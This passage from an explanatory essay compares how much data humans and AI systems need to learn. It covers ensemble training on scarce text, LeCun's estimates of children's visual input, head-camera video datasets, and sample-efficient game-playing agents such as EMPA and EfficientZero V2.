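Kim and colleagues got past this limit by training an ensemble of several networks and averaging their predictions. Each network starts from different random parameters and is trained on the text in a different order. An ensemble of three networks, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower error than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. A theory by Allen-Zhu and Li offers an explanation. When several clues point to the same answer, one network tends to learn only one of the clues, but different networks learn different ones. Consistent with this, the ensembles did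 best when each network was slightly overfitted, with twice the number of passes through the text and half the weight decay that worked best for a single network.

Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large networks would reach an error of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Such an ensemble can't be trained, so they estimated its error by extending one fitted curve and then fitting another to the results. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

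They found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves predict that the advantage stays about the same beyond that. Applying this prediction to Llama 3 would be a long extrapolation, since its corpus is more than 9,000 times larger than the largest one they tried.

An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation through distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. They used eight 300-million-parameter networks to generate new text, then trained a fresh network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its error was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best conventionally trained single network of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. The new network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. The saving in data therefore does not require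 a large model in daily use, although the ensemble must still be trained first.

The lower errors also came with higher scores on three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning. On average, the best ensemble scored 9 per cent higher than the best model trained without the stronger weight decay.

Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on an already trained model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and together the copies averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. The eight copies used about one-eighteenth as much text, but the comparison is uneven because Kim and colleagues had improved the training settings for the smaller corpus, while the run on 73 billion tokens used an earlier paper's settings. Updating the parameters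 after smaller batches of text alone raised the score on the smaller corpus from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

A weak baseline can reverse a result. Earlier papers had found that diffusion models beat ordinary language models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this, with errors of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they trained both with strong weight decay, the errors fell to 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from training the ordinary model badly. Even with weight decay, hiding random words in an ordinary model's input, as diffusion training does, helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

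### The Slowrun competition

Q Labs, an AI research company, has turned the same problem into a public competition. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest error on new text wins. One of the four tracks has almost no limit on computation. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens had matched a standard model trained on a billion. The ensemble's networks had 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, and ran some of their layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters.

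The record for that day took about 44 hours on two machines with eight H100 chips each. According to Q Labs, one hour on one such machine provides 100 times the computing a small standard model needs for a single pass through the text, so the record used nearly 9,000 times as much as that single pass.

The error on the unlimited track fell from 3.402 in late February to 3.001 on 23 April. In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced it to 2.987, which they count as a 12.9-fold saving. The saving was 16-fold when measured by accuracy on three question-answering tests instead of prediction error.

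Their method trains an ensemble with less computation. Instead of training every member from scratch, they raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles and saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, they also trained each new copy to match the previous copy's predictions. They then used a small set of text kept out of training to decide how much weight to give each copy. The June run produced 480 copies from five starting points and made 960 passes in total through 100 million tokens of text, so it processed 96 billion tokens.

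The Slowrun figures look better than those of Kim and colleagues partly because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues compare their results with a standard recipe that already repeats the text as often as is useful, whereas Q Labs compares its results with a model that reads its text once. Mandal and colleagues also trained a single network normally, and its error was 3.802 after one pass through the text and 3.365 after four. The three extra passes gave more than half of the reduction in error between the one-pass result and the June record.

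In experiments with a few hundred million tokens, extra computing has reduced the amount of text needed by a factor of about four to thirteen. That is useful to a company short of text, but it is small compared with the gap between people and recent models, which train on 40,000 to 400,000 times as many words as most people encounter. Q Labs says it is an open question whether the savings will last at larger scales.

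### Counting synapses as parameters

Knoche also attributes humans' data efficiency partly to the size of the brain. A synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell passes signals to another, somewhat resembles a parameter because its strength changes with learning. The human brain has an estimated total of about 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while the largest language models are rumoured to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than these models.

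The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much less text a larger model would need. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with 5 trillion parameters, a factor of 20. If a model that started with the best split between parameters and training text grew 20-fold, it could reach the same error with about 4.5 times less text, or 4.1 times less with the corrected constants. So even if synapses and parameters were exactly equivalent, size would explain only a small part of the gap in data efficiency.

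A defender of the size explanation can reply that this extrapolates the law much too far. A person with 100 trillion synapses who has met 200 million words has half a million synapses per word, whereas the highest ratio in any single network Kim and colleagues trained was seven parameters per token. Nobody has measurements near the brain's ratio, and a learning method suited to it might gain far more from size than gradient descent does. The ensembles also show that the same number of parameters can produce better results when arranged differently. But this reply gives up the simple claim that size explains people's data efficiency, because much of the explanation would then be the learning method.

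The analogy may also underestimate how much computation a single nerve cell does. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, neuroscientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asked in 2021 how large an artificial network must be to imitate one. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) describes how they used equations for neuron behaviour to calculate a cell's response to thousands of random inputs, then trained networks to give the same responses. One hidden unit was enough to imitate a simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, but imitating a pyramidal neuron from the cerebral cortex took seven layers of 128 units each. Nautilus gives five to eight layers as the general range.

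The difference seems to lie in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. They respond to where and when signals arrive, and combine signals over tens of milliseconds. If every such neuron is itself a deep network, an estimate of one parameter per synapse looks far too low.

This result calls for caution because the network imitated a detailed simulation of a cell, and much of that detail may not matter for what the cell does in a brain. An accurate physical model of a transistor is also complicated, even though a transistor in a computer only has to switch on and off. Nobody measured how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that number might also be large. Nor can we infer the computation needed to imitate a billion connected cells from the computation needed for one, because many details could average out.

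Parameters matter to the Chinchilla law, and so to data efficiency, because training sets them. But many of the numbers in the imitation network describe how a certain type of cell works, which a person need not learn from experience. A neuron can therefore be complicated without having as many adjustable settings as the network has parameters.

Even a very generous conversion less than doubles the estimated saving. If each synapse were worth a thousand parameters, the brain would be 20,000 times larger than a model with 5 trillion parameters. With the original constants, the saving would then be about 8.1-fold instead of 4.5-fold, close to the 8.5-fold ceiling for an infinitely large model.

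## What children learn through their senses

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data than a language model is trained on, because sight provides so much. If he is right, comparisons that count only words make children look far more data-efficient than they are.

### LeCun's sum

In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, multiplied the 2 million fibres of the two optic nerves by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by the 16,000 hours a child spends awake in the first four years:

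$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

The child's total is 1.15 petabytes, or 1,150 terabytes. For the language model, LeCun counted 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The child's total is 58 times as large, which LeCun rounds to 50. At that rate, a child takes in more data than the model after 300 hours, or about a month of waking time.

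The weakest number in LeCun's estimate is the rate of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second for each optic nerve fibre. These fibres belong to ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina. Koch and colleagues recorded from ganglion cells in guinea pig retinas while showing them natural scenes in motion. In *How much the eye tells the brain* (2006), they report average rates of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. LeCun's rate is about 6 to 13 times as high.

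Other measurements mostly agree. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a typical rate of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites higher averages of 21 and 13 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, still well below 80. All of these measurements come from animals, and the human figure is extrapolated from them. Kram (2006), in *Penn Researchers Calculate How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, reports the result as roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection.

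LeCun has since revised the estimate. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) assumes 1 byte a second per fibre, which is in line with the measurements, and 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each for the language model. The child now has about 115 terabytes of data and the model 90, so the ratio has dropped from 58 to 1.3. LeCun still concludes on the slide that the child has seen more data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes a talk in Paris where LeCun said the two amounts were about the same.

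Knoche repeated the calculation independently, assuming 10 bits a second per fibre and a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. Knoche counts the two eyes as providing 1.2 times as much information as one, because they see mostly the same scene. Knoche's calculation covers the first 12 years of life. The table's rows for age four apply the same rates to LeCun's 16,000 hours.

| Estimate | Child's age | Visual data (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Visual data ÷ text |
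|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 4 | 1,150 | 20 | 58 |
| LeCun, 2026 | 4 | 115 | 90 | 1.3 |
| Knoche's rates, text as stored | 4 | 86 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Knoche's rates, text as stored | 12 | 300 | 80 | 4 |
| Knoche's rates, text compressed | 4 | 86 | 20 | 4 |
| Knoche's rates, text compressed | 12 | 300 | 20 | 15 |

The last two rows allow for the predictability of English. A token takes 16 bits to store, but a reader can guess much of it from what came before, so it carries only about 4 bits of new information. Knoche's best guess for a 12-year-old is therefore 15. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation compresses the text fully but the child's vision only as far as the retina does. A child sees the same kitchen every morning for years, and most of what they see there is predictable. Knoche acknowledges this repetition but doesn't try to estimate it.

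The answer also depends on where in the visual system one counts. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits a second, and that the optic nerve carries 100 megabits a second at most. *The restless brain* gives much lower figures, with 1 megabit a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 bits a second reaching the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive. Over 16,000 hours, the cone cells' rate adds up to 11.5 petabytes, which is 144 times the size of an 80-terabyte corpus. The cortex's rate adds up to 72 gigabytes, which is less than a thousandth of that corpus.

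In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun describes the original petabyte as information that has reached the child's visual cortex. *The restless brain* estimates that the amount reaching the visual cortex is 16,000 times smaller.

A fair count of AI training data would also include pictures and video, as Byrnes pointed out in a comment on Knoche's post. According to LeCun's slides, Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, on a million hours of video. That is more than 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old, and comparing hours avoids having to convert sight into bytes. LeCun credits this line of models with "some level of common sense", but complains in the same slides that no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can. So abundant visual data has not been enough, at least when it consists of other people's videos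 and the learner can neither choose what to look at nor touch anything.

### Bits received and bits used

Data that reach the eye help a child learn only if the brain does something with them, and there is some evidence that it uses very little. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces two words a second, at about five characters a word. English carries about one bit per character, because so much of it is predictable, so the typist's rate is

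$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10\ \text{bits a second}.$$

People take in information at similar rates in very different activities. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. Identifying one arrangement out of all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The highest estimates Zheng and Meister list, for recognising objects and for reading, are between 28 and 50 bits a second.

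At 10 bits a second, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. The compressed text corpus is about 280,000 times larger, so counting this way gives a gap as large as the one from counting words.

But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits are the rate at which a person determines the outcome of a task. This includes which key a typist presses, but not how hard. The figure doesn't measure learning, since a child who watches a ball roll under a sofa may learn something from it without performing such a task.

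Zheng and Meister discuss this objection, and reply with an experiment on kittens. Researchers raised them among vertical stripes, so that they saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of at every angle. The wiring of their visual cortex changed in response. The range of angles had shrunk from 180 degrees to 40, and even if the kittens' brains adapted to this perfectly, they learned only

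$$\log_2(180/40) \approx 2\ \text{bits}.$$

Zheng and Meister argue that other general facts about how scenes look, such as the usual mix of colours, also contain only a few bits of information.

This shows that what a learner ends up knowing can be tiny compared with what it received. It is less informative about data efficiency, which depends on how much data a learner needs to learn something. A coin's bias might take only a few bits to write down but thousands of tosses to find out. Children also learn many particular things by sight that a general description of scenes does not cover, such as their relatives' faces and the layout of their home.

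Still, a child can't be storing most of what comes in through the senses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper limit on the brain's storage, found by multiplying about 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits each. That is around 60 terabytes, or a fifth of the visual data Knoche estimates for a 12-year-old, and the brain has to store non-visual information as well.

LeCun's own approach to AI discards detail. A model that tries to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel produces a blur, because nobody can predict every droplet of a splash. LeCun's models instead predict a simplified description of the scene that leaves out the droplets. If that is the right way to learn from video, the number of bytes arriving is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. Video may well be rich in information about the physical world, but multiplying fibres by seconds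 can't support that claim, because it measures how much data arrives and not what the data contain.

### People who have never seen

The strongest objection to explaining human learning by the volume of visual data is that people born blind do not need it. Byrnes observed in the same discussion that they are about as capable as sighted people except at tasks that require sight, and that this is also true of deafblind people. If the volume of visual data were the reason children need so few words, blind children should need far more words than sighted children, but they learn to talk in the same kinds of homes, from the same kinds of conversation.

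It is uncertain how much less data a blind child receives than a sighted one. Byrnes thinks that sight accounts for over 99 per cent of what the senses send to the brain, but had not checked the figure. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together supply as much data as sight. If a sighted child has received 86 terabytes of visual data by age four, a blind child would have received less than 1 terabyte in total by Byrnes's estimate and about 86 by Knoche's. The claim that the remaining senses supply as much data as a text corpus is defensible only with Knoche's figure.

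Blind people learn a good deal about sight. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a blind girl called Kelli. When she was about three, they told her to look up, and she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look, she felt it all over. She had worked out a meaning for "look" that suited the way she perceived things. She later understood that colour words apply to physical objects and not to ideas.

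In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Marina Bedny and colleagues asked adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. People blind from birth largely agreed with sighted people, even about distinctions such as "peek" and "stare" or "glow" and "sparkle". In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Bedny's group found that blind people agreed less with sighted people about the colours of particular things. But the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do, and made similar predictions about whether two objects of an unfamiliar kind would be the same colour.

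These adults had spent their lives among sighted people who talk about colour, so language can evidently convey a lot about a sense the listener lacks. The studies did not measure how many words this took, which a comparison of data efficiency would need. They also don't show how a learner with no senses would do, because a blind child can still touch objects, such as a cup, while people talk about them.

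Deafblind people come closer to that case. Helen Keller learned language from the age of six, through words spelled into her hand, and later earned a university degree. But she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and by then she may have received up to 40 per cent of the visual data a child receives by the age of four. Deafblindness from birth is rare and often comes with other disabilities, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the missing senses.

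So sight is not necessary for general intelligence, and the petabyte of visual data can't explain why people are data-efficient. A child may still need at least some experience of the world besides language, which several senses could provide. Sight might also make particular words easier for a sighted child to learn, even though blind children learn them in another way.

### What networks learn from a child's head camera

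Researchers can test part of this by training a network on video of what a child saw. The SAYCam dataset contains such video from three children, who wore head-mounted cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The recordings come to 221, 141 and 137 hours, and the longest is 1.4 per cent of LeCun's 16,000 hours.

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate network on each child's video, starting from random parameters and using no labels. They cut the video into segments of just under five minutes and trained the network to identify which segment each frame came from. Within a segment, the lighting and camera angle keep changing while the room and its objects mostly stay the same, so the network has to represent what stays the same to do well. Orhan and colleagues built in this principle, random colour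 changes that kept the network from relying on exact shades, and a network design suited to images.

They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on top of each to sort labelled frames into 26 categories, such as "car" and "chair". The frozen networks did well, and in some tests they beat a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks trained on the other two children's videos also worked on frames from the first child's video. An untrained network of the same design generally did poorly, which shows that the trained networks had learned something useful from the video.

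A few hundred hours of a child's view are therefore enough for a fairly general method to learn useful visual features. This is still some way from what a child does, because the final classifier needed labels. In the main test, it trained on half of a set of about 58,000 labelled frames, which is more labelling than any parent provides. Orhan and colleagues cite an estimate that a six-year-old knows about 14,000 words, having learned nine or ten a day.

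In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Lake, trained a model to match words with images. They used 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child and transcripts of what people said at the time. The training was contrastive, moving the model's representation of a frame towards that of the words spoken at that moment and away from that of other words. Given one of 22 common words and four pictures from the child's recordings, the model chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did much less well with pictures of objects photographed outside the child's world. The model had little or no grammar and produced no speech.

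A larger dataset, BabyView, has made a harder test possible. It contains recordings from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, and its 2025 version has 863 hours of video. In *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues, mainly from Meta, trained two kinds of model on it. One learned by contrast, like Vong's, and the other learned to generate the words that went with a picture. Both had standard designs for handling images and text, and were first trained on BabyView's images and transcripts separately. They also had help that children don't get, because speech-recognition software had already turned the speech into written words.

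The test has more than 3,700 two-choice questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Its words, including rare ones, come from each model's training vocabulary, so a model can't fail just because a word was missing from its training data. Lin and colleagues gave the same test to models trained on similar amounts of other material. Their alignment score is close to 0 if what people say fits the picture no better than a randomly chosen remark, and close to 1 if it fits far better.

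| Training material | Alignment | Contrastive model, % correct | Generative model, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Pictures with written captions | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the BabyView models learned almost nothing that this test can detect. Existing models trained on huge amounts of web data scored between 79 and 93 per cent.

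Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between what children hear and what they see. A caption describes its picture, whereas a parent might say "Not now, we're late" while the child looks at a shoe. To check this, they attached some of the captions to the wrong pictures. With a quarter of the captions wrong, the contrastive model's score fell only from 66.5 to 65.9. It was 61.2 with three quarters wrong and 48.8 with all of them wrong. The generative model's score fell more, from 61.9 to 57.7 with a quarter wrong and to 50.9, about the same as guessing, with three quarters wrong. So the contrastive model can learn despite many mismatched pairs as long as some good ones remain, but a child's day seems to contain too few good ones even for that model.

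The experiment shows that alignment matters, but alignment may not explain the whole difference. BabyView's utterances also average five words, compared with ten for the captions, and frames from a toddler's head-mounted camera are presumably messier than photographs people chose to publish.

BabyView models fall short of infants, though the comparison is loose. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), whom Orhan and colleagues cite, found that babies of six to nine months already seem to know common words for foods and parts of the body. A nine-month-old has been awake for perhaps 3,000 hours, over three times the length of the BabyView recordings, which are also split among 31 children. A lack of data could therefore explain some of the gap. Lin and colleagues have turned their test into a public challenge that allows only BabyView as training data. If someone does much better under that rule, the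 learning methods will have been at fault.

They also tested the language part of each model before and after training it together with pictures, which gives some evidence on whether sight makes words easier to learn. On BabyView, the contrastive model's language score fell from 72.4 to 71.4 and the generative model's from 58.8 to 54.6. BabyLM's entrants, who added still images to text, have also failed to improve language learning.

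The remedies Lin and colleagues suggest include tracking what people talk about over longer periods, and using gaze, pointing and the effects of actions to work out what a word refers to. The recordings contain only some of this information. A head camera may record a parent pointing at a dog, but it doesn't show where in the frame the child was looking, or what the dog felt like to touch.

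## Learning to play video games

In a video game, unlike in head-camera footage, the learner chooses actions and sees their results. The learner's data are also easy to count, in frames, moves or hours of play.

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described DQN, a network that learned Atari games from only the screen and the score. They trained it separately on each of 49 games for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester they compared it with had practised each game for about two hours. DQN reached more than 75 per cent of the tester's score on 29 of the games, after more than 450 times as much play. Newer programs have since beaten the tester's scores on about half of a set of 26 games after only two hours of play.

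DQN learns to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting slightly less. After a move, training shifts the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward from the move, s′ the next screen, Q the network's estimate for each action a′ available there, and γ a number just below 1. If a move earns nothing but leads to a screen where the best action is worth 10 points, and γ is 0.99, the estimate moves towards 9.9. Value spreads backwards from rewarded moves in this way, and until the program stumbles on a reward there is nothing to spread.

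*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) classes DQN as model-free, because it learns which actions lead to reward without learning how the game works. People also plan, and the paper conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no further practice.

### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed at learning a game comes from what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions in which players could learn less from the pictures, while the layout and the reward stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

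| Change to the pictures | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Effect of a similar change on a learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, spikes and monster | 4.3 | 11.1 | Not significant |
| Decoy blocks also hide which blocks matter | 7.7 | 20.2 | Not significant |
| Textures hide where a player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | Not significant |
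| No two platforms or ladders look alike either | 7.6 | 14.8 | Nearly twice as many moves |
| All of these at once | About 20 | 40 | Not tested |

The last column comes from a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the program. Most changes made little difference to the program, since it started without prior knowledge such as that keys open doors. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional design, which processes a pattern in the same way wherever it appears on the screen. So the program also had a prior, though a much weaker one than people have.

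Wrong assumptions slowed people more than having no assumptions. People took 6.1 minutes when the dangerous objects looked like coins and ice cream and other objects had equally misleading pictures. Reversing the arrow keys, or turning the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways, had a smaller effect, raising the time to about 3 minutes.

People still learned much faster than the program when the pictures were redrawn to hide familiar cues, so their priors do not appear to explain their whole advantage. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the redrawn ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the cues therefore cut the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The program could not learn the larger game at all. At the same rate of play, the 20 minutes people needed in the hardest version of that game would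 be about 60,000 inputs.

Those players still had other priors, such as knowing that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The rest of the gap could come from this remaining knowledge or from a better way of learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### A program with human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and built knowledge into a program called EMPA. It is based on the assumptions that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some move or chase others, that they affect each other only by touching, and that objects of the same kind always behave alike.

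EMPA considers a vast number of possible rule books, over 10<sup>37</sup> for a game with ten kinds of object, and starts by treating them all as equally likely. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a rule book, a is the actions so far and s is what happened. If a blue block disappears when the player touches it, every rule book in which blue blocks are solid walls becomes less probable. EMPA plans by simulating the game under the most probable rule book. It also plans to touch kinds of object whose effects it hasn't yet learned.

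The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. The objects were plain coloured squares for everyone, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. The measure of efficiency was

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{n} \times \frac{c}{t}$$

where c is how many levels the player finished, n how many the game has and t how many steps the player took. A player who finishes four of five levels in 800 steps scores 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of people's and ten times theirs on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

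People slow down when they lose part of their prior, and a program with a suitable prior needs very little data. But EMPA's prior suited these games better than any person's could. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and its rule books used the Video Game Description Language, the same language the games were written in, so the correct rules were nearly always among its candidates from the start. Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work as well when the prior fits the games less closely.

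In the discussion of Knoche's post, Byrnes objected that EMPA is not a neural network and so is no evidence about deep learning's data efficiency. That is correct, but the result still matters for explaining human learning, because it shows that a learner that starts with EMPA's assumptions can learn such games quickly without an unknown learning algorithm.

Neither experiment shows how people get their priors. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire them in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Babies have some notion of an object by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months.

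### Priors learned from text

Later programs like EMPA do not use the special language. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes a program in which a language model writes the rules of a game as Python code, and *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) extends that program so that it learns faster and uses fewer tokens. In both, the prior comes largely from the language model's pretraining.

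Language models can also play such games directly. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models games that 32 people had learned in a brain scanner. The models received the colours and positions of objects as text, and could reread their own earlier reasoning. Their parameters did not change, so any learning was in-context. The last column gives the median number of steps before the first win on a level, averaged over the games.

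| Learner | What it started with | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|
| People | A life's experience | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Pretraining, and hints about how such games work | 65 |
| EMPA | The language the games use | 312 |
| DDQN | Random parameters | 4,657 |

This is the strongest result so far for the view that the gap comes from priors, but the step counts leave out levels a learner never solved. People solved 75 per cent of levels and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65 per cent, although the models had to win each level twice before moving on. When V3.2 could not look back on its written reasoning, it solved only 18 per cent. After winning a level once, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models needed 45 to 88, partly because some repeated every detour from their first win. No one outside the companies knows how many similar games were in the pretraining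 data.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, reduced that last problem by inventing 20 text games with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The best human player had a higher peak score than Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 to 80.1), but Claude had the higher average over all attempts (61.0 to 53.5). The researchers picked the top players by their peak scores, and the average peak of the best five was 75.1, so an ordinary player would probably lose to the model. The top players did try more varied strategies and repeat themselves less. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) also found that language agents' gains from repeated play were noisier and less lasting than people's.

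Real Atari games are harder for models that take in pictures and text. In *AtariBench* (2026), programs each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game outperformed current models of this kind on 14 of 16 games. Broad pretraining evidently helps more with working out rules than with playing Atari well.

### Practice inside a world model

Another way to need fewer real moves is to get more practice out of each one. EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe, does this with a world model, as follows:

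1. The program plays some moves and stores each screen, action and reward.
2. One network condenses a screen into a short list of numbers, called a state.
3. A second network, the world model, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Training on the stored moves corrects its errors.
4. Before a real move, the program tries several actions in the world model and follows the most promising ones further ahead.
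5. Training makes the action that turned out best more probable in future, so the program also learns from moves it never made.
6. The program returns to stored moments and searches again with its improved networks, which gives it new lessons from old moves.

To value a situation, the program adds up the predicted rewards along an imagined path of H moves, then adds its estimate for the state where the path ends:

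$$\hat V = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^H V(\hat s_H)$$

If a program starts one imagined game of 15 moves from each of 1,000 stored moments, it gets 15,000 moves of practice without playing the real game. However, errors can build up over the imagined moves. If each prediction has a 95 per cent chance of being right, all 15 are right less than half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on real rewards early in training, when the world model is still poor.

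Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 games that allows a program 100,000 moves per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the tester's scores are still those from 2015, so the person and the program had about the same amount of practice. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and beat the tester on 15 games.

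| Game | Random play | Tester | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack alone account for about 40 per cent of the mean, so the median is the better summary. The choice of games also helps the program. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, though Private Eye seems to be an exception. Botos and colleagues used unfamiliar games and found that, counting its warm-up practice, EfficientZero V2 was about as far from human speed as DDQN.

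Programs can also get this far without a world model. BBF, from 2023, does so by reusing its stored moves more. DQN updated its network once every four moves, while BBF in its best version made eight updates per move and reached a median of 0.92. In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reported a median of 1.05 and wins on 14 games, also without a world model. EfficientZero V2's median from 2024 is still higher.

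In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, with two updates per move to reduce computing. The average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.84 to 0.96, whereas making one network about five times larger lowered it to 0.72. The five networks together used about eight times the computing of a single BBF network. Combining several networks also worked better than using one large one for language models trained on scarce text.

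In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, the first program to obtain a diamond in Minecraft without playing the game during training. They first trained a model to predict video of people playing Minecraft, given the players' actions. They then trained it to imitate those actions and predict rewards, and finally let it practise inside its own predictions, starting from recorded moments. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier program, VPT, used.

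That was still about 2,500 hours of other people's play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer that had no human recordings and found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play. Experienced players find diamonds in about 20 minutes, but that doesn't include the time they spent learning how.

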